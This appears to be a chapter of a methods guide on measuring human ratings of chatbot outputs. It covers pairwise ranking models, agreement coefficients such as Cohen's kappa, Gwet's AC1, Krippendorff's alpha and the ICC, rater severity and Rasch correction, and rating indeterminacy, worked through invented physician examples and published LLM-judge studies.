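The style-control formula for leaderboards extends this model. Suppose patients prefer chatbot A to chatbot B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. The odds are 1.5 that A beats B and 3 that B beats C. Under the model these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 4.5, or 82% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. If patients then choose A over C only 55% of the time, a single strength for each chatbot can't describe their preferences. They may be judging A against C on tone and the other pairs on content.

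The formula contains only the difference between strengths, so adding 10 to every chatbot's strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. No number of comparisons can therefore show whether any of the chatbots is good enough. This was one reason WMT stopped relying on rankings. In 2016 it tried scores from 0 to 100 alongside them, and the two methods ordered the systems similarly. Since the scores also gave an absolute measure of quality, WMT adopted them as its standard the following year.

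A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner was. If chatbot A's replies are slightly clearer than B's in 90 cases and dangerously wrong in the other 10, A wins 90% of the comparisons. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore propose asking people about whole systems. They gave 90 crowdworkers five stories each from four sizes of GPT-3 and from human writers, and asked for the percentage chance that one source was a better writer than another. The answers matched all five results the researchers expected from earlier work, such as a preference for each larger model over the next smaller one. Average ratings on a five-point scale matched only two.

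This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems. Two of the three mismatches were differences in the expected direction, of 0.32 and 0.24 points, that weren't statistically significant. The researchers argue that their sample was large enough to rule out noise, but a sample that large should have made differences of this size significant. Ratings of whole systems also depend on which replies each person happens to see. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of its replies, a rater who reads five of them has about a 5% chance of seeing an example.

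Organisers who want a ranking can still find out whether the winner is good enough. They can enter a specialist-approved answer as an unlabelled competitor, as WMT has done with its reference translations. If the best chatbot wins only 20% of its comparisons with that answer, its lead over other chatbots means little. Organisers can also let raters choose "both bad", as Anand and colleagues did for synthetic speech. If the question is safety, the raters would be pharmacists.

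## Measuring agreement between raters

Suppose two physicians independently mark the same 100 chatbot replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and agree on 90. How impressive that is depends on how often they would have agreed without reading carefully. Statisticians have proposed several coefficients that adjust for this, but these coefficients can differ widely for the same ratings.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

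*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs to which both raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but some matches happen by chance: two people tossing coins would agree half the time. GDPval's experts agreed on about 71% of comparisons, only 21 points above that level.

*Cohen's kappa* rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

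Here P_o is the percent agreement, written as a proportion, and P_e is how often the raters would match by chance. To calculate P_e, researchers imagine that each rater assigns labels at random, at the rates she actually used them. Suppose both physicians accept 45 replies, both reject 45, and each accepts five that the other rejects. Each has accepted half the replies, so by chance they would both accept 25% and both reject 25%. P_e is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

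### When nearly every reply is acceptable

Good chatbots rarely produce an even split of acceptable and unacceptable replies. The second column of figures below has the same 90 matches, but most of the replies are acceptable.

| | Even split | Mostly acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 85 |
| Both reject | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first physician accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second physician accepts | 5 | 5 |
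| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Each physician now accepts 90% of the replies, so P_e rises to 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82. That leaves only 18 percentage points of possible agreement above chance, and the physicians achieved 8 of them. Researchers call this the *prevalence problem* or the kappa paradox.

In the extreme case, one rater gives every output the same label, as happened on some tasks in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026). Kappa is then zero however often the other rater agrees, unless they agree on every output. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although its raters agreed about 13 of 14 models on one attribute and all 14 on the other. The second zero is odd, because when both raters give every model the same label, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa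 is undefined.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula with a different P_e. For two labels,

P_e = 2p(1 − p)

where p is the average share of outputs that the raters accept. With p = 0.9, P_e is 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72/0.82, or 0.88. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this P_e can never exceed 0.5.

Kappa and AC1 are based on different assumptions about chance agreement. Kappa treats a physician who accepts 90% of replies as if she would have accepted about 90% of any batch. But she may have accepted 90% because 90% were acceptable, in which case the chatbot's quality lowers kappa. AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on replies they can't decide about, and that such replies are rare when one label dominates. But some raters do accept out of habit. If both physicians stopped reading and accepted 90% of replies at random, they would still agree on about 82%. Kappa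 would be about 0, as it should be, while AC1 would be 0.78.

Neither coefficient can settle the matter, because the counts don't show why the physicians accepted so many replies. It helps to report agreement separately for each label. In the right-hand column, the physicians gave 180 "acceptable" verdicts in total, and the other physician agreed with 170 of them (94%). They gave 20 "unacceptable" verdicts, and the other physician agreed with only 10 (50%). A hospital that wants raters to catch dangerous replies should worry about the low agreement on "unacceptable" verdicts, which the AC1 of 0.88 doesn't reflect.

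Researchers can also avoid the problem by choosing a more balanced set of outputs. In RewardBench, a benchmark for AI judges, the standard software lists the better response first in every pair, so the correct label is always "A" and every judge gets a kappa of zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, put the responses in random order, and the kappas of 21 judges then ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. Balancing acceptable and unacceptable replies is harder, but organisers can add known bad replies to the set they use to test raters, as long as they disclose it.

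### Ordered scales and more than two raters

With ordinary kappa, a 4 against a 5 counts as complete disagreement, just like a 1 against a 5. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit. Researchers assign a penalty to each kind of disagreement, and

κ_w = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance)

A *linear* penalty is the distance between the two scores, and a *quadratic* penalty is its square. Suppose the first physician scores four replies 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the second scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores always differ by one point, so the average observed penalty is 1 under either method. The expected penalty is the average over all pairings of the first physician's scores with the second's, which is 1.5 for distances and 3.5 for squares. Linear weighted kappa is therefore 0.33 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.71, while ordinary kappa is −0.23. A paper that reports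 "weighted kappa" without naming the weights could mean either weighted figure.

Quadratic weights penalize small disagreements much less than large ones. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, all the disagreements about how easily people could obtain and run a model were one level apart, and quadratic weighted kappa was 0.912. This weighting is reasonable if one level hardly matters, but it would be misleading if a 2 meant "dangerous" and a 3 meant "safe".

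Weighting kappa doesn't solve the prevalence problem either. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of AI-extracted legal reasoning, most of the two annotators' quality ratings had the same value, which made weighted kappa unstable and sometimes negative. For a count that varied more from case to case, weighted kappa was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights.

*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to three or more raters by counting the pairs of raters who agree. When the three specialists split two to one over the ibuprofen reply, one of the three pairs agreed, so observed agreement on that reply was 1/3. Suppose they judge ten replies. They unanimously accept six, unanimously reject two, and accept the other two by two votes to one. The average observed agreement is 0.87. The specialists cast 22 of their 30 votes for "acceptable", which gives a P_e of 0.61 and a kappa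 of 0.66. Every reply needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different replies.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is the most flexible of these coefficients. It works for any number of raters, several kinds of scale and incomplete data:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the set. Researchers choose how to measure disagreement. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) treats scores from 1 to 5 as evenly spaced, and the usual measure for such scores is the squared difference. Ordinal scales have their own version. With squared differences, D_o for the two physicians' eight scores is 1 and D_e is 3.43, so alpha is 0.71.

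James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these coefficients, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label everything. The two are close only when the raters use each label at about the same rate as each other, because alpha estimates chance agreement from their pooled labels, while kappa uses each rater's labels separately. If one physician accepts 50 of 100 replies and the other accepts those 50 and 40 more, kappa is 0.20 and alpha is 0.05.

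### Same ranking, different scores

Two physicians who score four replies 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 3, 4 never give the same reply the same score, yet their scores have a correlation of 1.00. They rank the replies identically, but the second scores each one a point lower. If a hospital required at least a 4, the first physician would pass two replies and the second only one.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) handles this by splitting the variation in scores into parts. Let V_o be the variance between outputs, V_r the variance between raters' average levels and V_e whatever is left over. Then for a single rating,

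ICC for consistency = V_o / (V_o + V_e)

ICC for absolute agreement = V_o / (V_o + V_r + V_e)

The four replies have average scores of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, with a variance of 1.67. The physicians' own averages are 3.5 and 2.5, with a variance of 0.50. Nothing is left over, so V_e is 0. The ICC is 1.00 for consistency and 1.67/2.17, or 0.77, for absolute agreement. (With real data, software first removes the part of V_o and V_r that random error would produce.)

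Consistency is enough if every rater scores every output and only the ranking matters. Absolute agreement is better if there is a pass mark, or if different people rate different outputs and nobody adjusts for harsh raters. A third version, the *one-way* ICC, ignores who gave which score and is 0.74 here. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating all three. If they are nearly equal, raters don't differ systematically. If consistency is clearly higher than absolute agreement, some raters are harsher than others, and the one-way figure is misleading.

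The table shows which data each coefficient suits.

| Coefficient | Data | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels, as a plain description | Two, or every pair in a group |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered labels | The same two throughout |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered categories | The same two throughout |
| Fleiss' kappa | Unordered labels | Three or more per output, always the same number |
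| Krippendorff's alpha | Labels, ordered categories or numbers | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered labels (a version called AC2 covers ordered ones) | Two or more |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers with roughly equal steps | Two or more |

### One rater or the average of several

Averaging ratings reduces their random error. If r is the reliability of one rater, the *Spearman-Brown formula* gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

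R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.50 and three raters, R is 1.5/2, or 0.75. Five raters would give 0.83 and nine would give 0.90. The formula assumes that the raters are interchangeable and that their errors are independent.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had five AI models write one-sentence interpretations of what people said in interviews with mathematics teachers. Trained evaluators rated 60 of these interpretations from 1 to 5, with three ratings for each. The reliability of a single rating was 0.545 for accuracy and 0.492 for both nuance and coherence. The reliability of the average of three ratings was 0.782 for accuracy and 0.744 for the other two, as the formula predicts. Han and colleagues analysed the averages, so the higher figures apply to their results. The lower figures would apply if someone repeated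 the exercise with one evaluator.

The researchers' choice of ICC is more doubtful. Three of the four evaluators rated each interpretation, in rotation, but the researchers used the consistency ICC, which excludes differences in severity. If one evaluator was a full point harsher than the others, the average scores of the 45 interpretations she rated fell by a third of a point, while the other 15 were unaffected. A one-way ICC would have counted this difference as error.

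Almost any average rating looks reliable if there are enough raters. *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment* reports that when one group of 265 people rated the accuracy of information, the ICC was 0.31 for a single rater and 0.99 for the group's average. Both figures are correct, but someone who saw only the 0.99 might think the 265 people agreed closely.

### When the outputs hardly vary

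Reliability depends on how much the outputs' true scores vary, as well as on the raters. Suppose the raters' random error has a variance of 0.25. If the outputs' true scores have a variance of 1, the ICC is 1/1.25, or 0.80. If the same raters, with the same error variance, score outputs whose true scores have a variance of 0.05, the ICC is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 chatbots the same 30 messages, one a day, from an imaginary user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Four psychology students rated how far each reply recognised this, from 1 (naive engagement) to 4 (a stable clinical view). Alpha was 0.761 over all the replies and 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which moved from the bottom of the scale to the top within days. The students agreed most on four chatbots that stayed at 1 throughout, including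 Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, yet alpha for these was below zero.

For example, suppose two raters score the same 30 replies. Each gives one reply a 2 and the rest a 1, but they give the 2 to different replies. They agree on 28 of 30, or 93%. But 2s are so rare that two ratings drawn at random would disagree about as rarely, so alpha is −0.02. The raters may have been careful, but their ratings can't show which of the 30 replies was better, perhaps because none was.

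Conversely, a few very bad outputs in the sample will raise alpha, because everyone can tell them from the rest. A high overall alpha is therefore weak evidence that raters can distinguish between two good chatbots.

### Exact agreement that overstates discrimination

Norman and colleagues compared the verdicts of 21 AI judges with existing labels. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which experts had picked the better response or declared a tie, the judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, accounts for only part of this gap. If the three labels were equally common, P_e would be about a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which the researchers dropped when calculating exact agreement but apparently kept for kappa.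 Handling ties badly would therefore lower a judge's kappa a lot without affecting its exact agreement.

JudgeBench is a cleaner example because one response in each pair is objectively correct. GPT-4o picked the correct response in 66.7% of pairs, compared with about 50% expected from random guessing, and its kappa was 0.31. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 had nearly identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457) but very different ones on JudgeBench (0.309, 0.487 and 0.606), so validating these judges only on MT-Bench would have made them seem interchangeable.

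If a study reports that physicians agreed on 85% of pairwise choices, readers should check whether the physicians could declare a tie and, if so, whether the 85% includes ties.

### What "substantial" agreement means

Many papers translate coefficients into words. In the best-known scheme, by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. Other researchers use different thresholds. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) takes 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement but adds that many texts require 0.80.

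Labels such as "substantial" also hide which coefficient was used. If two physicians agree on 90 of 100 replies, their kappa is "substantial" when the replies are evenly split between acceptable and unacceptable, but only "moderate" when most are acceptable. AC1 would make the second case "almost perfect", although *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the labels don't apply to AC1 and that its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

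Labels for the ICC also vary. Han and colleagues called their ICC of 0.744 "acceptable". It would be "moderate" under Koo and Li's guidelines, as summarised in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* classes anything above 0.74 as "excellent".

How much agreement is enough depends on the decision the ratings will inform. Single ratings with a reliability of 0.50 may be adequate for comparing two chatbots' average scores over 2,000 replies, because random errors largely cancel out, but they are a poor basis for deciding whether one reply is safe to send to a patient.

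### When agreement is high for the wrong reasons

None of these coefficients can detect an error that all the raters share, such as one that two physicians learned from the same outdated guideline. James warns that expert groups with similar backgrounds may agree closely while amplifying shared biases.

Psychias and Gao (2026), in *AD4EDU*, compiled 45 rules for describing lecture slides aloud to blind and low-vision students. On pairs of descriptions that differed in one respect, two AI judges agreed on 93.5% of the pairs that both could decide. Four blind or low-vision raters agreed with one another much less, with an alpha of 0.14 over 400 pairs. When two descriptions differed in length, the AI judge that applied the rules matched the raters' choices only 16.5% of the time, as the rules favoured brevity and the raters preferred more detail. The raters heard each description on its own,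 and might have valued detail less in a real lecture, where a longer description could overlap with the lecturer's speech. Even so, the AI judges' agreement did not show that they were measuring what listeners wanted.

A rater's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of validity than agreement between raters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small AI model, LLaMA-3-8B, score 300 responses three times each. The model gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, but its scores correlated at only 0.275 with the average scores from nine people. Those people agreed closely with one another (average pairwise correlation of 0.967), so noise in their ratings can't explain the mismatch.

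Organisers can usually raise agreement by training raters, and often should. In the delusion study, the students also flagged replies in which the chatbot told the user both to stop the conversation and to see a professional. They interpreted this so differently that one flagged 6% of replies and another 38%, with an alpha of 0.17. Sterna and colleagues removed this confusion by splitting the flag into two stricter definitions, which two coders applied to 43 replies. Kappa was 0.90 for explicit advice to limit or stop using the chatbot and 0.68 for any recommendation of professional help.

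Training becomes harmful when it replaces a difficult judgement with an easy one. Suppose physicians disagree about which replies are complete, so the organisers tell them to mark a reply complete if it names a dose, a side effect and a time to see a doctor. Agreement would rise sharply, but the ibuprofen reply could pass by mentioning an upset stomach, even if it left out the kidneys. The physicians would be checking for three items, which is narrower than judging completeness.

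To check whether training has narrowed the construct that raters measure, the organisers could have specialists who didn't attend the training judge some of the same replies in their own way. If the trained raters agree more with one another but less with the specialists, the training has probably narrowed the construct. Low agreement isn't always a fault that training should correct, since some outputs deserve more than one reasonable rating.

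### What a study should report

A study should report how many people rated each output, whether the same people rated all of them, and whether they worked independently. Agreement should be calculated from the ratings made before any discussion, as in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, because agreement reached through discussion doesn't show how closely the raters' own judgments matched. The study should report a separate agreement figure for each construct.

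Studies should report an agreement coefficient together with the percent agreement and the number of outputs that received each label or score. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because, in safety tests, nearly every answer to a question such as "Did the model refuse?" may be "no". With two raters and two labels, the counts for the four possible pairs of labels fit on one line and let readers calculate any coefficient they prefer.

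Researchers also have to name the exact version of the statistic they used. They need to report the weights for weighted kappa and the measure of disagreement for alpha. For the ICC, Koo and Li ask for the statistical model, whether the figure describes one rating or an average, whether it measures consistency or absolute agreement, and a confidence interval.

Confidence intervals for agreement are often wide. The kappa of 0.80 for the evenly split replies has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.92. The kappa of 0.44 also comes from 100 replies, but its interval is wider, about 0.16 to 0.73, because only 15 of those replies received a rejection from any rater. *Systematic evaluation of Merkel cell carcinoma clinical practice guidelines* describes an ICC of 0.83 as good, but the interval runs from 0.11 to 1.00, so agreement may have been anywhere from very low to perfect.

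When there is no simple formula for the interval, researchers can use a *bootstrap*. They randomly draw a new sample from the original set of outputs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Tiwari used 5,000 repetitions for the correlations between AI and human scores. When several outputs answer the same question, as Tiwari's did, drawing whole questions with all their answers is safer. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so drawing them separately may make the interval too narrow.

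For the ibuprofen study, with invented figures, the report might read: "Three physicians from a pool of 12 independently scored each of 200 replies before any discussion. The one-way intraclass correlation was 0.52 for a single score (95% interval 0.44 to 0.60) and 0.76 for the average of three (0.70 to 0.82). We used the average score in the analysis. At least one physician called the reply dangerous in 61 cases, and all three did in 20 of those."

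## Separating the output from the rater

When each physician scores a different set of replies, a chatbot can rank lower simply because its replies went to a harsh physician. Suppose reply X deserves a 4 and goes to a physician who scores everything one point too low. Reply Y deserves a 3.5 and goes to one who scores everything half a point too high. X gets a 3 and Y gets a 4, so the worse reply gets the higher score.

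Suppose one physician gives reply X a 3 and another gives reply Y a 4. Two perfectly calibrated physicians would give these scores if X deserved a 3 and Y a 4, so the scores alone can't show whether the first physician is stricter. But suppose both physicians also score a third reply, and the first gives it a 2 and the second a 3.5. Since they scored the same reply, the 1.5-point gap must come from the physicians or from random error. If the gap is entirely due to strictness, adding 1.5 to the first physician's score for X raises it to 4.5, half a point above Y.

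The shared reply shows only how the physicians differ, not whether the first is too harsh or the second too lenient. This is enough to produce a ranking but not to apply a pass mark. Physicians who share no replies can still be linked through a colleague who shares some with each of them, though every link adds error. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5, ten shared replies estimate the difference between two physicians with a standard error of 0.22. Across a chain of three links, each with ten shared replies, the standard error rises to 0.39. Without any link, researchers have to assume that both physicians received equally good replies.

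Organisers can avoid most of the problem by having every physician score both chatbots. A harsh physician then lowers both averages equally, so her harshness doesn't affect the comparison. The methods below are for data in which some physicians scored only one chatbot.

### Severity, centrality and halo

*Severity* is a rater's tendency to score lower than other raters, whatever the output. *Centrality* is a tendency to avoid both ends of the scale. The table shows how severity, centrality and a halo effect like the one suspected in the caregivers' ratings would each change the scores of two replies. Scores are listed in the order clarity, accuracy, completeness.

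| Rater | Clear but flawed reply | Clumsy but accurate reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 5, 2, 3 | 2, 5, 4 |
| Severe | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 3 |
| Central | 4, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| Halo from clarity | 5, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 2 |

Severity is the easiest to correct, because adding a point to every score restores the originals. Centrality shrinks the differences between the outputs' scores, so a correction has to widen them. The halo rater has reversed the order of the two replies on accuracy, and applying the same adjustment to all her scores can't undo that.

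### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam boards have long faced the same problem with essays. One of their standard tools is the *many-facet Rasch model*, which describes the odds that a rater gives a score of k rather than the score just below it:

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

| Term | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the output | 1.0 |
| δ | Difficulty of the item, meaning how hard it is to score well on this criterion | 0.5 |
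| ρ | Severity of the rater | 1.0 |
| τ_k | Threshold between the score k and the one below it | 0 |

If k is 4, the right-hand side is −0.5, so the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 are e^−0.5, or 0.61. When this rater gives the reply a 3 or a 4, it is a 4 about 38% of the time. For a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 scoring the same reply, the right-hand side is 1.0 and the figure is 73%.

Software estimates all the terms together from the full set of scores. Researchers then compare outputs by their θ, which excludes the estimated effects of rater and criterion. In one version of the model, each rater also has her own thresholds. A central rater's thresholds are far apart, because she gives a 5 only to superb replies and a 1 only to terrible ones. The standard deviation of her thresholds therefore measures her centrality. The model has no term for halo.

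### Generalizability theory

The Rasch model adjusts individual scores. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological and educational tests, helps researchers plan a study whose scores need less adjusting. Researchers first estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. The intraclass correlation splits this variation into outputs, raters and a remainder. Generalizability theory allows more sources, such as criteria, occasions and systems, and combinations of sources, as when a physician is harsh only towards one chatbot.

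Suppose the variance in scores is 0.50 between replies and 0.20 between physicians, with a residual variance of 0.30. Two physicians score all of chatbot A's replies and two others score all of B's. Differences in the physicians' severity add an error to the gap between the chatbots' average scores. This error has a variance of 0.20/2 + 0.20/2 = 0.20, or a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Collecting more replies would not reduce it. Using 20 physicians for each chatbot would cut the standard deviation to 0.14 points, and using the same physicians for both would remove the error, except where a physician is harsher on one chatbot than on the other.

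Once severity cancels out, the same figures can be used to compare ways of dividing 3,000 ratings per chatbot. If physicians rate 1,000 replies three times each, the chatbot's average has a standard error of √(0.50/1,000 + 0.30/3,000), or 0.024. If they rate 3,000 replies once each, it is 0.016. One rating per reply is therefore more efficient for comparing averages, but it can't show whether physicians disagree about a reply. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, propose a method for balancing the number of items against the number of raters per item, so that a benchmark's results are reproducible and still capture disagreement.

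### Fifteen raters and 19 ways to summarise the news

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the many-facet Rasch model to ratings from an early OpenAI project on training models with human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 "policies", the project's word for ways of producing a summary. Most were versions of AI models, but one used a human writer's summary and another used the article's first three sentences.

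At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures are low partly because so many scores were 7s. On factual accuracy, raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time.

The model identified raters 2, 6 and 8 as lenient and raters 4, 10 and 12 as fairly severe. Rater 10 also kept to the middle of the scale. The ranking of the best AI models depended on the method:

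| Method | Leading AI models |
|---|---|
| Average scores | T5, then a model trained on news summaries, then the larger human-feedback model |
| Rasch-type model without rater terms | T5, then the larger human-feedback model |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Two human-feedback models, then T5 and the model trained on news summaries |

After the full adjustment, the two human-feedback models also outranked the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw averages misrepresent the models, some of which looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

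There are two reasons to doubt that explanation. The larger human-feedback model had already moved up a place before the researchers added any rater terms. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, so much the same mix of harsh and lenient raters should have scored every policy.

The adjustment relies on little overlap between raters. The researchers couldn't estimate a single model that included the policies, so they fitted one model per policy, with an average of about 20 double-rated summaries in each. Connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 such summaries. Each fit also has its own zero point, and the paper describes no step that puts the 19 fits on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept, which seems right because the results show that the choice of model can change a ranking, but not which ranking is correct.

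Even with plenty of overlap, the model measures severity against the other raters, not the truth. The severe raters, 4, 10 and 12, were also the ones whose scores didn't cluster at 7. They may have been too strict, or they may have read more carefully. If a kidney specialist in the ibuprofen study marked down many replies for errors that her colleagues missed, the model would class her as severe and raise those replies' scores. Before correcting for a severe rater, organisers should have someone check a sample of her low scores.

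### When more than one rating is reasonable

Correcting for severity makes sense only if each output deserves one particular score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an output has no single correct score. *Rating indeterminacy* means that a single rater may consider several ratings of an output reasonable, because context is missing or the instructions define the quality being rated too loosely.

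Suppose a chatbot answers the ibuprofen question by only telling the woman to ask her pharmacist, and a physician is asked whether that is helpful. The physician might think "yes", because the pharmacist will give safe advice, and also "no", because the woman still doesn't know what to take. Under *forced choice*, the physician has to pick one. Alternatively, the physician can mark every rating she considers reasonable, which gives a *response set*.

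Suppose that 40 of 100 physicians consider only "yes" reasonable, 30 consider only "no" reasonable, and 30 consider both reasonable. If each physician must choose one answer and the last group splits evenly, 55 answer "yes" and 45 answer "no". Researchers can aggregate the answers in four ways.

| Answers collected | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Keep the most common answer | Yes |
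| Forced choice | Keep the shares | Yes 55%, no 45% |
| Response sets | Keep every answer that at least half consider reasonable | Yes and no |
| Response sets | Keep the share who consider each answer reasonable | Yes 70%, no 60% |

The forced choices would also have split 55 to 45 if 55 physicians had considered only "yes" reasonable and 45 only "no". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices do not determine the response sets unless the form has an option for every combination of answers. A yes-or-no question would need a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it when both answers are reasonable.

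This affects which AI model developers choose to replace human raters. They usually pick the one that agrees best with people's forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues compared eight older commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. On one task, deciding whether online comments were toxic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with people's forced choices and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers compared response sets instead, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, they report that judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices did up to 31% worse.

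The reversals happen because people and AI judges can hold the same view of a comment but choose different answers. If both consider "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable, but people tend to choose "not toxic" and the judge tends to choose "toxic", forced-choice ratings will show a disagreement that doesn't exist.

However, the researchers had real response sets only from the AI judges. The human data contained only forced choices, so they had to assume how often someone who chose one answer would also have accepted the other. Suppose 20 of 100 people called a comment toxic. If 30% of the other 80 would also have accepted "toxic", the share who consider it reasonable rises from 20% to 44%. A moderator who removes comments at 40% would then remove this one. The researchers tried a range of assumptions based on how the AI judges behaved, but people may behave differently. The experiment therefore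 shows that the ranking of judges can depend on how often people would accept both answers, which developers rarely measure, but it doesn't establish that Mistral Small was the better judge of toxicity.

Measuring it might not take much extra data. In the researchers' simulations, collecting both kinds of answer for a small subset of 100 ratings worked almost as well as having response sets for everything. But response sets take raters more effort, and the method doesn't cover continuous scales such as 0 to 100.

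### Noise to remove or information to keep

Researchers who keep only the majority's label treat disagreement as noise. Others, often called perspectivists, argue that people legitimately see some outputs differently and that the data should preserve those differences. Each view is right about some disagreements, so the practical problem is to tell which ones are noise.

Repeat ratings by the same person are the most direct evidence of whether disagreement is random or comes from stable differences between raters. Suppose two physicians disagree on 30% of replies, and a month later each rates the replies again without seeing her earlier answers. If each contradicts herself on 28%, the disagreement is mostly random, and averaging more ratings is a sensible remedy. If each contradicts herself on only 5%, most of the disagreement comes from stable differences between them, and an average would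 describe neither physician's view. In generalizability theory, repeat ratings split the leftover variance of 0.30 into a part specific to this physician's view of this reply and a random part.

Forced choice can make this test misleading. A physician who considers both "yes" and "no" reasonable may choose "yes" in March and "no" in April without being careless either time. If she is allowed to mark both answers and does so both times, her responses show that her view is stable, so it is worth collecting response sets in at least some of the repeats.

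A stable view can also be wrong. A physician who has never seen the guideline will approve the ibuprofen reply every time. As with the patient, the way to test her view is to tell her about the kidney risk and ask again. Perspectivists have the better case when raters keep their views after seeing the same facts, but if a rater has missed something, keeping her verdict as a "perspective" preserves an error.

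Sometimes the instructions are at fault. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) describes a check on a labelling scheme that experts designed to find persuasive values in commercial documents. Disagreement was concentrated in a few criteria with unclear boundaries, and nearly half of the sentences that the scheme covered fell into more than one category. The criteria need rewriting, since neither better raters nor a severity correction would fix the problem.

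### Weighting raters by their apparent reliability

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to rank AI systems that keeps some of the disagreement between raters. StableVal starts from the majority labels and estimates how often each rater gives each label to outputs of each true quality. It then uses those estimates to revise the labels, and repeats both steps until the results settle. An output's credit is its expected quality given everyone's ratings.

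Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time calls a reply correct, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it incorrect. Majority vote gives the reply 0. If correct and incorrect replies are equally common and the raters err independently, the relative weight for "correct" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144, and for "incorrect" 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The probability that the reply is correct is 0.144/0.180, so StableVal gives it 0.8. Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates reliability in a similar way, but the version the researchers tested rounds the result, so the reply would get 1.

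Bonagiri and colleagues tested how much rankings moved when they used only some of the raters. On MT-Bench, with 65 raters and six older models, the standard deviation of a model's rank averaged 0.259 places under majority vote, 0.223 under Dawid–Skene and 0.197 under StableVal. With all the raters, no model changed rank. On two other datasets, each with only two systems, the ranking did not change under any method. On the smallest dataset, with two raters and 78 ratings, StableVal was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503).

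Some of the disagreement on MT-Bench may have come from the way votes were converted into labels rather than from the raters. Each original vote was a choice between two responses, and the researchers turned it into a label for each response. The same response could therefore be labeled correct when compared with a weaker one and incorrect when compared with a stronger one.

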